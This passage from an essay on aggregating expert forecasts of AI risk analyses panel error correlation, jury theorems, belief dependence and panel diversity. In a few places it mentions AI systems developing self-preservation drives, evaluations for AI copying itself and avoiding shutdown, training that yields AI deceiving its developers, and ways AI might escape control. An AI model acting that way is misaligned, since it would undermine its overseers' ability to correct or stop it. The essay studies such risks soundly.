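| GDP growth, 2050 | 20% | 80% | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 40% | 60% | 0.33 | 3.0 |

The economists mostly agreed with one another about growth in 2030 but acknowledged that they could all be far off. If they judged their uncertainty correctly, most of their error will be shared. Their ρ would be even higher if they were overconfident and lower if they were underconfident.

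The 0.80 for growth is close to the 0.80 to 0.84 that Diebold and colleagues measured among professional forecasters, using decades of known outcomes. This mildly supports the method, though one match could be luck.

The difference in subject probably explains part of the contrast with LEAP. Recessions, wars and pandemics affect economic growth, and no economist can foresee them, so they add to everyone's stated uncertainty and error. Benchmark scores and driverless taxis are less exposed to such shocks. The two projects also asked for different percentiles, and the 10th and 90th leave much less of each distribution to guesswork. Neither project asked for ranges on the probability of extinction, so applying either result to that question requires further extrapolation.

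### Do beliefs about AI fall into two groups?

A panel with two schools of thought might be worth about two independent experts, however many people belong to each school. The best-known attempt to find such schools is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The paper reports that experts cluster into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

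Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. Three statements formed the "tool" view: future AIs will be tools without their own goals, people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and we can always turn off AIs that misbehave. Two others formed the "agent" view: advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

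The evidence for two clusters is a network of correlations between statements. Field kept the statements with the strongest correlations and linked pairs with a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, because answers to one statement account for about 6% of the variation in answers to the other.

More importantly, the clusters group statements, not people. Height and weight are correlated, but this doesn't divide people into two types. The same correlations could appear if respondents lay on a continuous scale from relaxed to worried, with most of them near the middle. To find two groups of people, Field would have needed to sort respondents by their whole set of answers and check for a gap between the groups, and the survey reports no such test.

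The published percentages suggest that many respondents held views from both clusters. Before reading anything, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements, even though the statements belong to opposite clusters. A majority (57%) also agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about, but this belief had little correlation with any other, so it didn't fit either cluster.

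The gap between professions looks larger. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while industry professionals gave 3.57. But every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's work. Their similar answers could reflect that fellowship as much as the profession.

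Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried, and suggested that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. If so, the "tool" view would partly reflect a lack of information, and the panel would contain fewer worked-out positions than it seems to. One measure of knowledge was familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This familiarity had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it again accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

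The figures for this concept are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and a table lists 63% as having never heard of it or having only heard of it. The other 37% must have known at least a little about it, so the abstract overstates respondents' ignorance.

Even the correct figures can't show whether familiarity with AI risk or concern about it came first, because people who already think that AI is dangerous have more reason to read about it. Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in some cases an argument about AI risk, and their views hardly changed afterwards. That counts slightly against unfamiliarity as the explanation, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

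The adversarial collaboration of 2023 had two much clearer camps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, over eight weeks of discussion the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned members and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The gap narrowed only slightly, and many members didn't attribute the changes in their estimates to the project's arguments.

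Since the institute recruited these people to disagree, it's more informative to see where the camps came back together:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years, including very low well-being | 40% | 30% |
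| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The 22 members gave essentially the same answer on whether powerful AI will arrive this century, but they were 405 years apart on when AI will take over from humans as the main influence on events. The number of viewpoints on a panel therefore depends on the question. The institute notes that members of the same camp also disagreed about which dangers from AI were most likely and how likely they were, so two people who both say 20% might be worried about different things.

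### How many premises are behind the disagreement?

Another way to count viewpoints is to look for the premises that lead people to different estimates. LEAP's experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys. The organisers grouped the answers to an open-ended question about AI's main cognitive limitations into seven limitations, such as making things up, reasoning shallowly and lacking long-term memory. They grouped answers about what might hold back the use of AI into eight barriers. The answers of hundreds of people therefore fit under seven or eight broad headings on each subject, though the organisers chose those headings and could have made the lists longer or shorter.

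A panel member's profession doesn't tell us which premises they hold. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and few were statistically significant. Half of the variance in LEAP forecasts comes from disagreement between individuals, but the four professions don't usefully count as four viewpoints.

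The Forecasting Research Institute identified four main premises on which the camps in the adversarial collaboration differed:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in all relevant areas
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Modest differences on each of these premises could produce the huge gap in the final estimates. Suppose a catastrophe requires all four to go badly and people multiply the four probabilities. Someone who puts each at 67% gets 20%, while someone who puts each at 19% gets about 0.12%. A 3.6-fold difference on each premise becomes a 167-fold difference in the final estimate.

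The camps' general outlooks suggest that members did not choose their positions on the four premises independently. If they had, a large panel would contain many combinations of positions, and its members' errors would be quite varied. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a long wait for superhuman AI more plausible, implies that society will have more time to respond, and makes a sudden extinction seem unlikely. The concerned members started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. That starting point makes several of the alarming answers more plausible at once. A member's positions on all four premises could therefore follow mostly from a single assumption.

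The camps may also have combined their premises differently. According to a reader's comment on the institute's summary, the concerned members' first point in describing their own position was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics' summary of that position left this point out. Even if two people are equally unsure about each step, one will get a low risk of extinction by multiplying the chances of several things going wrong, and the other will get a high risk by multiplying the chances of several things going right.

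If the whole disagreement depended on one premise that would be tested soon, a single short-range question should resolve much of it. The members looked hard for such questions, and one of their best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of opponents. This is consistent with disagreement over several separate premises, but equally with disagreement over one deep premise that nothing before 2030 will test. The institute also notes that a question both sides expected to settle the matter would already have brought them closer.

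The questions that would most change the concerned members' minds were mostly about aligning AI with human intentions, while those for the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. These look like different bodies of evidence, which supports counting at least two viewpoints. But one of the most informative questions for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People who expect to change their views when their colleagues do aren't fully independent sources of information, even if each can give good reasons.

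The economists' forecasts allow a more quantitative test. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. Each economist estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast economic growth, both overall and under the rapid scenario. Researchers can then split the variance in the forecasts into disagreement about how fast AI will improve and disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

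Almost all the economists' disagreement about growth in 2030 was about how fast the economy would grow at a given pace of AI progress. This made up 16.1% of the total variance, while disagreement about the pace itself made up just 0.3%. The rest was the economists' own uncertainty. They did disagree about the pace, with a quarter of them giving the slow scenario a probability below 17% and another quarter giving it 60% or more. But this had little effect on their growth forecasts because they didn't expect growth to differ much between scenarios. Their median forecasts of annual growth were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress.

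This contradicts a 2025 analysis by the economist Tom Cunningham, who concluded that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about AI itself. The calculation may be flawed because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so any disagreement about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. But a rough estimate from the medians and probabilities above suggests that this could explain only about a tenth of the 16.1%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that economists may also have imagined different levels of AI under the same label, though the economists' written reasons suggest that most read the scenarios in similar ways.

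Economists who agreed about the pace of AI still differed over how fast businesses would adopt it, whether new jobs would replace lost ones, how long productivity gains would take to appear, and how governments would respond. The adversarial collaboration similarly found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong source of disagreement about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both projects, so the findings aren't entirely independent. Still, they suggest that panel members can hold different premises about the consequences of AI even if they all expect similar technology.

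The evidence suggests at least two broad viewpoints about catastrophic risk, probably with a few variants of each. It doesn't support dozens. One or two members could also hold a rare viewpoint that medians and averages would hide.

### Viewpoints are not the same as effective experts

Climate scientists face a similar counting problem, because many climate models share computer code and assumptions. One method they use starts with a table of the correlations between the errors of every pair of models. From this table it calculates eigenvalues, numbers that measure how much of the total variation follows each of several unrelated patterns. For n models the eigenvalues, written λ, add up to n, and the number of distinct patterns is roughly

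$$\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\dots+\lambda_n^2}$$

If the models are all unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the answer is n. If they are all identical, one eigenvalue is n, the rest are zero, and the answer is 1.

Applied to a panel in which every pair of experts has the same ρ, the expression becomes n/(1+(n−1)ρ²). This is the formula for the effective number of experts with ρ squared, so the results can be much higher. For 339 experts:

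| ρ | Distinct patterns | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Both columns are correct. The number of patterns measures how varied the members' errors are, while the effective number measures how much that variety improves the panel's average. Averaging does not reduce the shared pattern at all.

A climate scientist can compare a model with temperature and rainfall measurements from all over the world, but an AI panel has only a few dozen resolved questions. The method can't find more patterns than there are questions, and with so few questions, a good deal of chance variation would look like real patterns.

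How much a panel gains from averaging on any one question also depends on the true answer, which a count of viewpoints ignores. If every member of the adversarial collaboration held their camp's median view, the panel would contain two viewpoints and its average would be about 10%. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2100, this panel will have been worth 2.0 independent experts, because averaging halved the concerned camp's error and the sceptics had almost none. If one does happen, the panel will have been worth 1.01, because both camps thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

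## How much does agreement among correlated experts prove?

If most of a panel accepts a claim, such as that an advanced AI would resist being switched off, people tend to treat the size of the majority as evidence. The usual justification is a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that the claim is either true or false, that panel members judge it independently, and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, adding members makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

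If three jurors are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 jurors the figure is 75%, and with 101 it is 98%.

Independent jurors should also disagree fairly often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers take each side in about 61% of cases. A hundred such advisers would be unanimous on fewer than one question in 30,000. So if a large panel is unanimous, either the question was easy or its members probably did not judge independently. Sasahara and colleagues note that correlated errors can make unanimous mistakes more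 common.

### Majorities with correlated votes

Krishna Ladha's 1992 study of correlated votes is one of the best known. According to *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List 2002), models of dependent votes had usually kept Condorcet's conclusion as long as the correlation wasn't too high. The majority's accuracy still approached 100% as the jury grew, but more slowly. Kaniovski (2008) showed that when jurors are equally competent, positive correlation makes the majority less accurate, and adding jurors can lower its accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size.

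The correlation alone doesn't determine how accurate a very large majority will be. Here are two invented panels:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | Half of them; each member is right 86% of the time | Four fifths of them; each member is right 78% of the time |
| Harder questions | Half of them; each member is right 54% of the time | One fifth of them; each member is right 38% of the time |
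| Average accuracy of a member | 70% | 70% |
| Correlation between two members being right | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy of a very large majority | Close to 100% | Close to 80% |

On some questions, Panel B's members are more likely to be wrong than right, and on those a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) argues that real groups nearly always face some questions on which shared evidence, concepts and methods mislead most of their members. It therefore rejects the idea that huge groups become infallible, but still finds it plausible that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

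### When everyone has the same evidence

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences jurors' votes only through a shared body of evidence. Jurors vote according to how they interpret that evidence. They may notice different parts of it or read it differently, but they have no other information. For each body of evidence there is a best interpretation, which a perfect reasoner would give, and each juror is more likely than not to reach it.

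Even the best interpretation of the evidence can be wrong. In one example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to conclude that the hair's owner was there, which is the best interpretation of the hair but is false.

Call the probability that the evidence isn't misleading r, and assume that it's the same whether the claim is true or false. If M is the accuracy that Condorcet's theorem would give a jury of that size, then

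$$\text{accuracy of the majority} = rM + (1-r)(1-M)$$

The second term covers cases in which the evidence misleads and the majority also misreads it, so that the two mistakes cancel. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the majority's accuracy approaches r. If the evidence misleads one time in five, and each juror reaches the best interpretation 60% of the time, the results are:

| Jurors | Accuracy with independent evidence | Accuracy with shared evidence |
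|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 11 | 75% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

Juries of more skilful jurors reach 80% with fewer members, but they can't exceed it. If each juror reaches the best interpretation 90% of the time, a jury of eleven is already at about 80%.

The ceiling also limits how much you should learn from unanimity. Suppose you give a claim about AI a 10% chance of being true, and then eleven experts all accept it. If they have independent evidence and are each right 60% of the time, your probability should rise to 91%. If they share evidence that is misleading one time in five, their agreement can multiply the odds by at most four (0.8 divided by 0.2), which would raise your probability to 31%, however many experts agree.

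The published version, Dietrich and List (2004), suggests that this model fits many expert panels as well as courtrooms. It probably fits AI panels in part, because many members have read the same few reports. But a new member who has run a different experiment adds to the evidence and could raise the ceiling. Discussion among existing members can't raise it by itself, because the model already includes everything they know in the evidence. Nobody knows r for arguments about AI catastrophe, so the 80% is only an illustration.

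### Does a follower's opinion count?

Philosophers have debated whether someone who got a belief from another person adds any support to it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a newcomer who has already heard from the guru learns nothing from hearing the followers repeat him.

Goldman shows this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable some evidence is if a claim H is true with how probable it is if H is false. Write X for "the first person believes H" and Y for "the second person believes H". Learning both facts multiplies the odds of H by

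$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,\,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\,\text{not }H)}$$

A second believer adds evidence for H only if they are more likely to agree with the first when H is true than when it is false. A blind follower agrees either way, so the second fraction is 1 divided by 1 and the odds don't change. The fraction is also 1 for someone who agrees 80% of the time in both cases.

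David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but holds that dependent opinions can add support. He argues that Goldman's proof to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the supporting examples are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey made a similar case in 2013, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes and answers. Lackey distinguishes people who parrot a source from people who rely on it but use their own judgment. Someone in the second group may have double-checked the claim, or at least checked that the source was reliable.

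There is less disagreement about double-checking than it seems. Goldman himself says that a listener adds evidence if they hear someone's reasons, think of objections that person had missed, and find that the objections fail. In Barnett's example, a student named Chad copies answers from Beth in a logic exam. Beth is right five times in six, or 83% of the time. If Chad copies blindly, an answer they agree on is still 83% likely to be right. If he worked alone and was as reliable as Beth, the likelihood would be 96%. If he copies but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake, and never changes a correct answer, it is 91%.

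The harder case is someone who checks the source but not the claim. Suppose Chad looks into Beth's record, decides she's good at logic and copies her exam answer. Lackey thinks his agreement gives us some extra reason to trust the answer. Barnett replies that the extra reason is Chad's favourable opinion of Beth. If we already knew that opinion, it would make no difference whether he copied her or missed the exam through illness. This seems right, so we should count his opinion of her only once.

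By Barnett's own test, a second opinion adds nothing if an outsider who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. But Barnett recognises that an unpredictable opinion can be worthless too. If Chad rolls a die and copies Beth unless it lands on six, we can't be sure what he'll write, but we learn nothing new about the problem from his answer. Goldman's ratio already covers this case, because Chad copies Beth five times in six whether she's right or wrong.

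Dependence can make agreement more convincing. Suppose two experts, judging independently, each accept 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. They both accept 49% of true claims and 9% of false ones, so they are 5.4 times as likely to both accept a true claim as a false one. If one defers to the other, the figures are 70% and 30%, and this ratio falls to 2.3. But if they discuss the evidence, and the discussion mostly helps them recognise true claims, they might both accept 65% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a ratio of 6.5.

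### Ten readers of one report

Suppose a report argues that a common training method will produce AI systems that deceive their developers. Ten researchers read the report and accept its argument, seven on trust and three after trying hard to refute it and failing. How much should their agreement persuade someone who thinks the argument is 50% likely to be correct?

If each of the seven trusting readers would have accepted the report's argument 90% of the time whether or not it was correct, their agreement adds no evidence by Goldman's ratio. Lackey could give them some credit if they had first checked the author's record, but on Barnett's account the only new evidence would be their opinion of the author. The same applies to the LEAP experts who took Demis Hassabis's word about a Millennium Prize Problem.

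The three critics' agreement counts for more than the other readers'. Suppose a critic who tries to refute an argument ends up accepting it 80% of the time if it is correct and 40% of the time if it is incorrect. Each failed refutation then doubles the odds that the argument is correct, so three independent ones raise the probability from 50% to 89%. Coady, Lackey, Goldman and Barnett could all accept a calculation like this. Counting all ten readers as independent critics would give 99.9%.

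The 89% depends on what the critics checked. If all three ran the same check and were bound to get the same result, they count as one critic and the probability is 67%. If the report's weak point is an experiment that none of them could repeat, they would have missed a flaw in it anyway, so the probability stays at 50%. Dietrich and List's ceiling applies here too, because careful reading can't correct misleading data.

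The estimate also depends on whether we would have heard from critics who found a flaw. By the same figures, each such critic divides the odds by three, so one would lower the 89% to 73% and two would lower it to 47%. A researcher who finds a flaw may lose interest in AI risk and never join a panel on it, so panels may over-represent people who looked for a flaw and found none.

Usually, nobody knows how correlated the critics' judgments were. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) look for the strategy with the best guaranteed result whatever the correlation. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, that strategy is to use the single best source and ignore the rest. A funder deciding whether to act on the report would then listen only to the most reliable critic. This rule is very cautious, because it gives up everything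 the other two would add if they were even partly independent. De Oliveira and colleagues find that with more than two possible actions, it can be best to use different sources for different parts of the decision.

### Sceptics who share a reason

The judgments of people who dismiss AI risk can be just as correlated. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. If a thousand people reach a low estimate only by applying this assumption to AI, their estimates together provide about as much evidence as one person's.

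Barnett gives an example with the same structure. One person judges the sex of a chick from its head movements, and millions of others judge it from the way it struts. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person says female and the millions say male, the chance that the chick is male is 50%. The millions count as one opinion because they all use the same method, even though they may never have met. That opinion can still be strong evidence. If it were the only evidence, we should be 90% sure that the chick was male. Similarly, "the world usually changes slowly" may be a very good guide to the future.

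As with the ten readers, how much a sceptic's disagreement counts against an argument depends on whether a correct argument would have convinced them. Most respondents in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. They may have had other good reasons for their views, but those views are hardly evidence against an argument they didn't know. A sceptic who studied the argument closely and found a flaw provides much stronger evidence.

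The experts and the superforecasters in the XPT kept their opinions through months of debate, but this gives little support to either group's view. If they would have kept their opinions however good the opposing arguments were, keeping them is no evidence for either view.

Agreement between people we expect to disagree can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent people. Barnett's examples are two reliable contrarians who look for chances to contradict each other, and two people with complementary skills who rarely make mistakes in the same area. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration both expected powerful AI this century. Because they disagreed about so much else, their agreement is more persuasive than the same forecast from 22 people on one side. It would be less persuasive if both sides had extrapolated the same trend, and the same caveat applies to the similar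 forecasts that LEAP received from different professions.

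## When does a more varied panel beat a larger one?

An organiser with twenty places to fill can invite people from one circle or from several. The one-group formula can't compare these options because it assumes that every pair of experts has the same error correlation. Errors are probably more correlated between two people who trained together and read the same forums than between two people from different fields.

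### Several groups instead of one

Suppose a panel consists of K groups of m people, all equally accurate. The error correlation is a for two members of the same group and b for members of different groups. Any one member's errors have a correlation of 1 with themselves, a with those of each of the m−1 others in the group, and b with those of each of the (K−1)m people outside it. Adding these up for all Km members gives the squared error of the panel's average, and from it

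$$\text{effective number} = \frac{Km}{1+(m-1)a+(K-1)mb}$$

If a and b are equal, this is just the one-group formula. Here are some results for an a of 0.6 and a b of 0.2:

| Panel | Members | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 20 | 20 | 1.61 |
| One group of 40 | 40 | 1.64 |
| Two groups of 10 | 20 | 2.38 |
| Four groups of 5 | 20 | 3.13 |
| One person from each of four groups | 4 | 2.50 |

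Doubling the single-group panel of twenty adds 0.03 of an independent expert, while drawing the twenty people from four groups instead adds about 1.5. Two people from different groups are worth 1.67 independent experts, which is the upper limit for a panel drawn from one group, however large.

The benefit depends on the gap between a and b. If b is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the four groups of five are equivalent to only 1.8 independent experts. That could easily happen if the groups have different job titles but all take their view of AI from the same few reports. Nobody has measured a and b for an AI panel on catastrophe, so these values are only illustrations.

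Real groups are rarely the same size. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* gives a formula for the variance of a weighted average that works for groups of any size. For every pair of members, it multiplies their two weights by the covariance of their errors (or by the average product of their errors, if constant bias counts), then sums the results. The formula shows how easily a large group can outweigh a small one.

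Delemazure, Durand and Mathieu (2023), in *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training*, consider 24 equally accurate estimators, 20 of them strongly correlated with each other and four independent of all the rest. The twenty dominate a plain average. If we assume a correlation of 0.8 between each pair of the twenty, the plain average is about as accurate as an average of 1.8 independent experts. Averaging the twenty first, then weighting that average equally with each of the other four, raises the figure to 5.2.

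A median can be even less responsive. In another example from Delemazure and colleagues, two of three estimators are exact clones, so the median is always the clones' answer, whatever the third estimator says. AI panels usually publish medians, so inviting a few people with an unusual viewpoint may barely change the published number, even if they are right.

### Accuracy against variety

So far, we have assumed that every group is equally accurate. Lamberson and Page drop this assumption in *Optimal Forecasting Groups* (2012). They divide forecasters into types, so that members of the same type are equally accurate and errors covary more within a type than between types. They find that a small panel should have a majority from the more accurate type, while a large panel should consist mostly of the type whose members' errors covary least.

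To see why, suppose type A forecasters are typically 10 points off and type B forecasters 15 points off. Their average squared errors are 100 and 225. The error covariance is 70 between two As, 45 between two Bs, and 30 between an A and a B. The panel's typical error is then:

| Panel | 3 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| All type A | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| All type B | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Best mixture | 8.7 (2 A, 1 B) | 6.5 (29 A, 71 B) |

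In this example, a panel of a hundred less accurate forecasters (Bs) does better than a panel of a hundred more accurate ones (As). Most of a B's error is private, so averaging over a large panel reduces it from 225 to 45, while an A's error falls only from 100 to 70 because most of it is shared. In a panel of three, the Bs' private errors cancel much less. Most members should be Bs once the panel has more than six members.

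A low correlation isn't enough, because the relevant quantity is the covariance of the forecasters' errors. If type B forecasters were typically 30 points off and their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the covariance would be 90. A panel of them would be worse than a panel of type A forecasters at any size.

It's hard to say which type AI experts and superforecasters correspond to. The experts' forecasts came closer to the actual results on the XPT's AI benchmarks, but the superforecasters may not be the more varied group, because many of them know one another and have discussed forecasting for years.

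Some experimental evidence fits the first half of Lamberson and Page's result. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) reports that the average of a few chosen experts, typically three to six, was regularly more accurate than the average of a much larger crowd. But a panel on AI catastrophes would be harder to choose, because no expert has a track record on them.

Organisers usually face a narrower decision, which is whether to add one particular person. Let V be the average squared error of the current panel's average, n its size, and $s_N^2$ the newcomer's average squared error. Let c be the average product of the newcomer's error and the panel's. Including the newcomer with equal weight changes V to

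$$\frac{n^2V + 2nc + s_N^2}{(n+1)^2}$$

which is an improvement if

$$s_N^2 + 2nc < (2n+1)V$$

The newcomer's overlap with the panel gets 2n times the weight of the newcomer's own inaccuracy, so overlap matters more as the panel grows. For a given panel, the two trade off linearly. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* proves a related result about choosing the best members for a whole panel: when the panel is large, diversity trades off linearly with accuracy.

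Take ten experts who are each typically 20 points off, with a ρ of 0.5. Their average has a squared error of 220. The table shows what happens after various people join:

| Newcomer | Typical error | Correlation with each member | Panel's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another similar expert | 20 | 0.5 | 218 |
| Less accurate, unrelated errors | 40 | 0 | 195 |
| Less accurate, opposite errors | 40 | −0.2 | 169 |
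| Less accurate, partly related errors | 40 | 0.3 | 235 |

Adding someone twice as inaccurate as the existing members can help a ten-member panel far more than adding an eleventh expert of the usual kind, if that person's correlation with the members is low enough. If it is above about 0.19, the newcomer makes the panel worse, even when the members are more correlated with one another.

In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) derive a general condition for a weighted average of a group's judgments to be more accurate than a randomly chosen member, allowing for bias, unequal accuracy and correlation. They conclude that members' judgments should ideally be as negatively correlated as possible, rather than independent, and compare such members to a hedge in a financial portfolio. The third newcomer in the table is a hedge of this kind.

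A panel on AI risk has limited scope for members' errors to offset each other. If every pair of members has the same error correlation, ρ, it can't be lower than −1/(n−1), or about −0.01 for a hundred people, because otherwise the average would have a negative squared error. The limit is stricter for probabilities. Once the outcome of a yes-or-no question is known, everyone's errors point the same way, so ρ can't be negative, even between a sceptic and someone who expects disaster. (It could be negative if we measured errors from the probability a perfect reasoner would give, but we can't.) Recruiting people who make opposite mistakes is more realistic for questions about dates, revenue or benchmark scores.

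### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known argument for variety is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. According to the University of Michigan's *Random groups solve problems better than select groups*, they found that groups of randomly selected problem solvers outperformed, on average, groups made up of the best individuals. The random groups did better because their members saw problems differently and searched for solutions in different ways. According to PBS's *When Does the Wisdom of the Crowds Turn Into the Madness*, the best individuals were too similar to one another, which more than offset their skill.

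The theorem is about people who take turns improving a plan. Suppose there are ten possible plans and one is best. Anna gets stuck at two of the other nine, meaning she can't see how to improve them. Ben gets stuck at three and Carla at four. Anna is the best individual, but a second person who thinks exactly like her gets stuck at the same two plans, so the pair does no better than she does alone. If Ben and Carla never get stuck at the same plan, they can hand the work back and forth until they reach the best one.

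The general result is that a big enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally big group of top performers if four conditions hold. No solver can ever make a plan worse, and none can always find the best plan alone. Every inferior plan must be one that someone in the population can improve. The pool of candidates must also be large enough that the top performers are all copies of the single best solver.

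The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the published theorem contained an error and that the corrected version was trivial. With its conditions spelled out, the theorem shows little more than that many copies of one solver are no better than one, and that a group able to improve every inferior plan will reach the best plan. Her criticism seems fair when the theorem is used as evidence about real groups. A university department's five best people are not copies of one person, and a random group may not include someone who can get past each obstacle.

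Even if we accept all the conditions, the theorem doesn't apply to probability estimates. In Hong and Page's model, everyone can recognise a better plan when they see it, so the group keeps good suggestions and drops bad ones. A panel estimating the probability of a catastrophe has no such test. If nine people say 5% and one says 60%, a plain average rises to 10.5% whether the tenth person is insightful or confused.

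Some of the work behind a risk estimate does resemble a search, though, such as listing ways an AI system might escape its developers' control or looking for flaws in a published argument. Someone with unusual training may spot a flaw that the best-known specialists all missed, and the specialists can then confirm it. Variety is more likely to help with this kind of task than with the final estimate.

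### Background and reasoning

An organiser can see a candidate's profession, age or nationality but not how they reason, and may use those traits as a proxy for reasoning. *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (University of Michigan, 2018) reports surveys and simulations in which small crowds could be wiser than individuals, but making the crowd demographically diverse mattered far less than having a crowd at all. Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan's *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy* varied the composition of online groups on several traits at once and found that diversity improved accuracy, by an amount that depended on group size. The two findings are compatible, since a mixture of several traits may reflect differences in reasoning that demographic categories miss.

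LEAP has the best data on professional background. Murphy and colleagues found that its four professions made similar forecasts, and that the experts as a whole broadly agreed with the superforecasters. This may suggest that the forecasts are robust, because people with very different training reached similar answers. But the forecasts may also be similar because everyone relied on the same benchmark charts, company announcements and background figures.

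The group formula shows why LEAP's comparison can't settle this. We can treat each expert's error as the sum of a part shared by the whole panel, a part shared by their profession, and a private part. The panel-wide part's share of the average squared error is b, and the panel-wide and profession parts together make up a share a. When we compare two professions' average forecasts, the panel-wide part cancels out, so the comparison gives information about a − b but not about b.

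Suppose the gap a − b is 0.02. Here are two panels with that gap, each with four professions of 85 people, or about as many experts as LEAP has:

| | a | b | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly private errors | 0.12 | 0.10 | 9.3 |
| Mostly shared errors | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.2 |

Differences between professions would be equally small on both panels, even though the first is worth more than seven times as many independent experts as the second. The same goes for the similarity between experts and superforecasters. For example, the two groups' median forecasts of METR's time horizon were nearly identical, and both will probably prove too low. However, one question is not enough to generalise from.

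LEAP suggests that recruiting equal numbers from four professions is a poor way to get variety on the topics it covered. If a and b are almost equal, it hardly matters how an organiser distributes the places. On extinction, the useful divisions were between AI experts and superforecasters, who differed about eightfold in the XPT, and between the camps in the adversarial collaboration, who differed by much more. An organiser who wants varied errors on that question would do better to ask candidates about a few key premises, such as how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, and recruit people who answer differently. This could still bring in people whose unusual answers are bad, so the accuracy condition applies too.

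### AI forecasters as panel members

AI models can now answer a panel's questions at almost no cost, and an organiser could add a dozen of them in an afternoon. They would form at least one extra group, with a correlation of a among their own judgments and b between their judgments and the humans'.

There is now a good deal of evidence about how strongly AI models' errors are correlated, though most of it concerns judging text instead of forecasting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could never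 raise this above 2.6.

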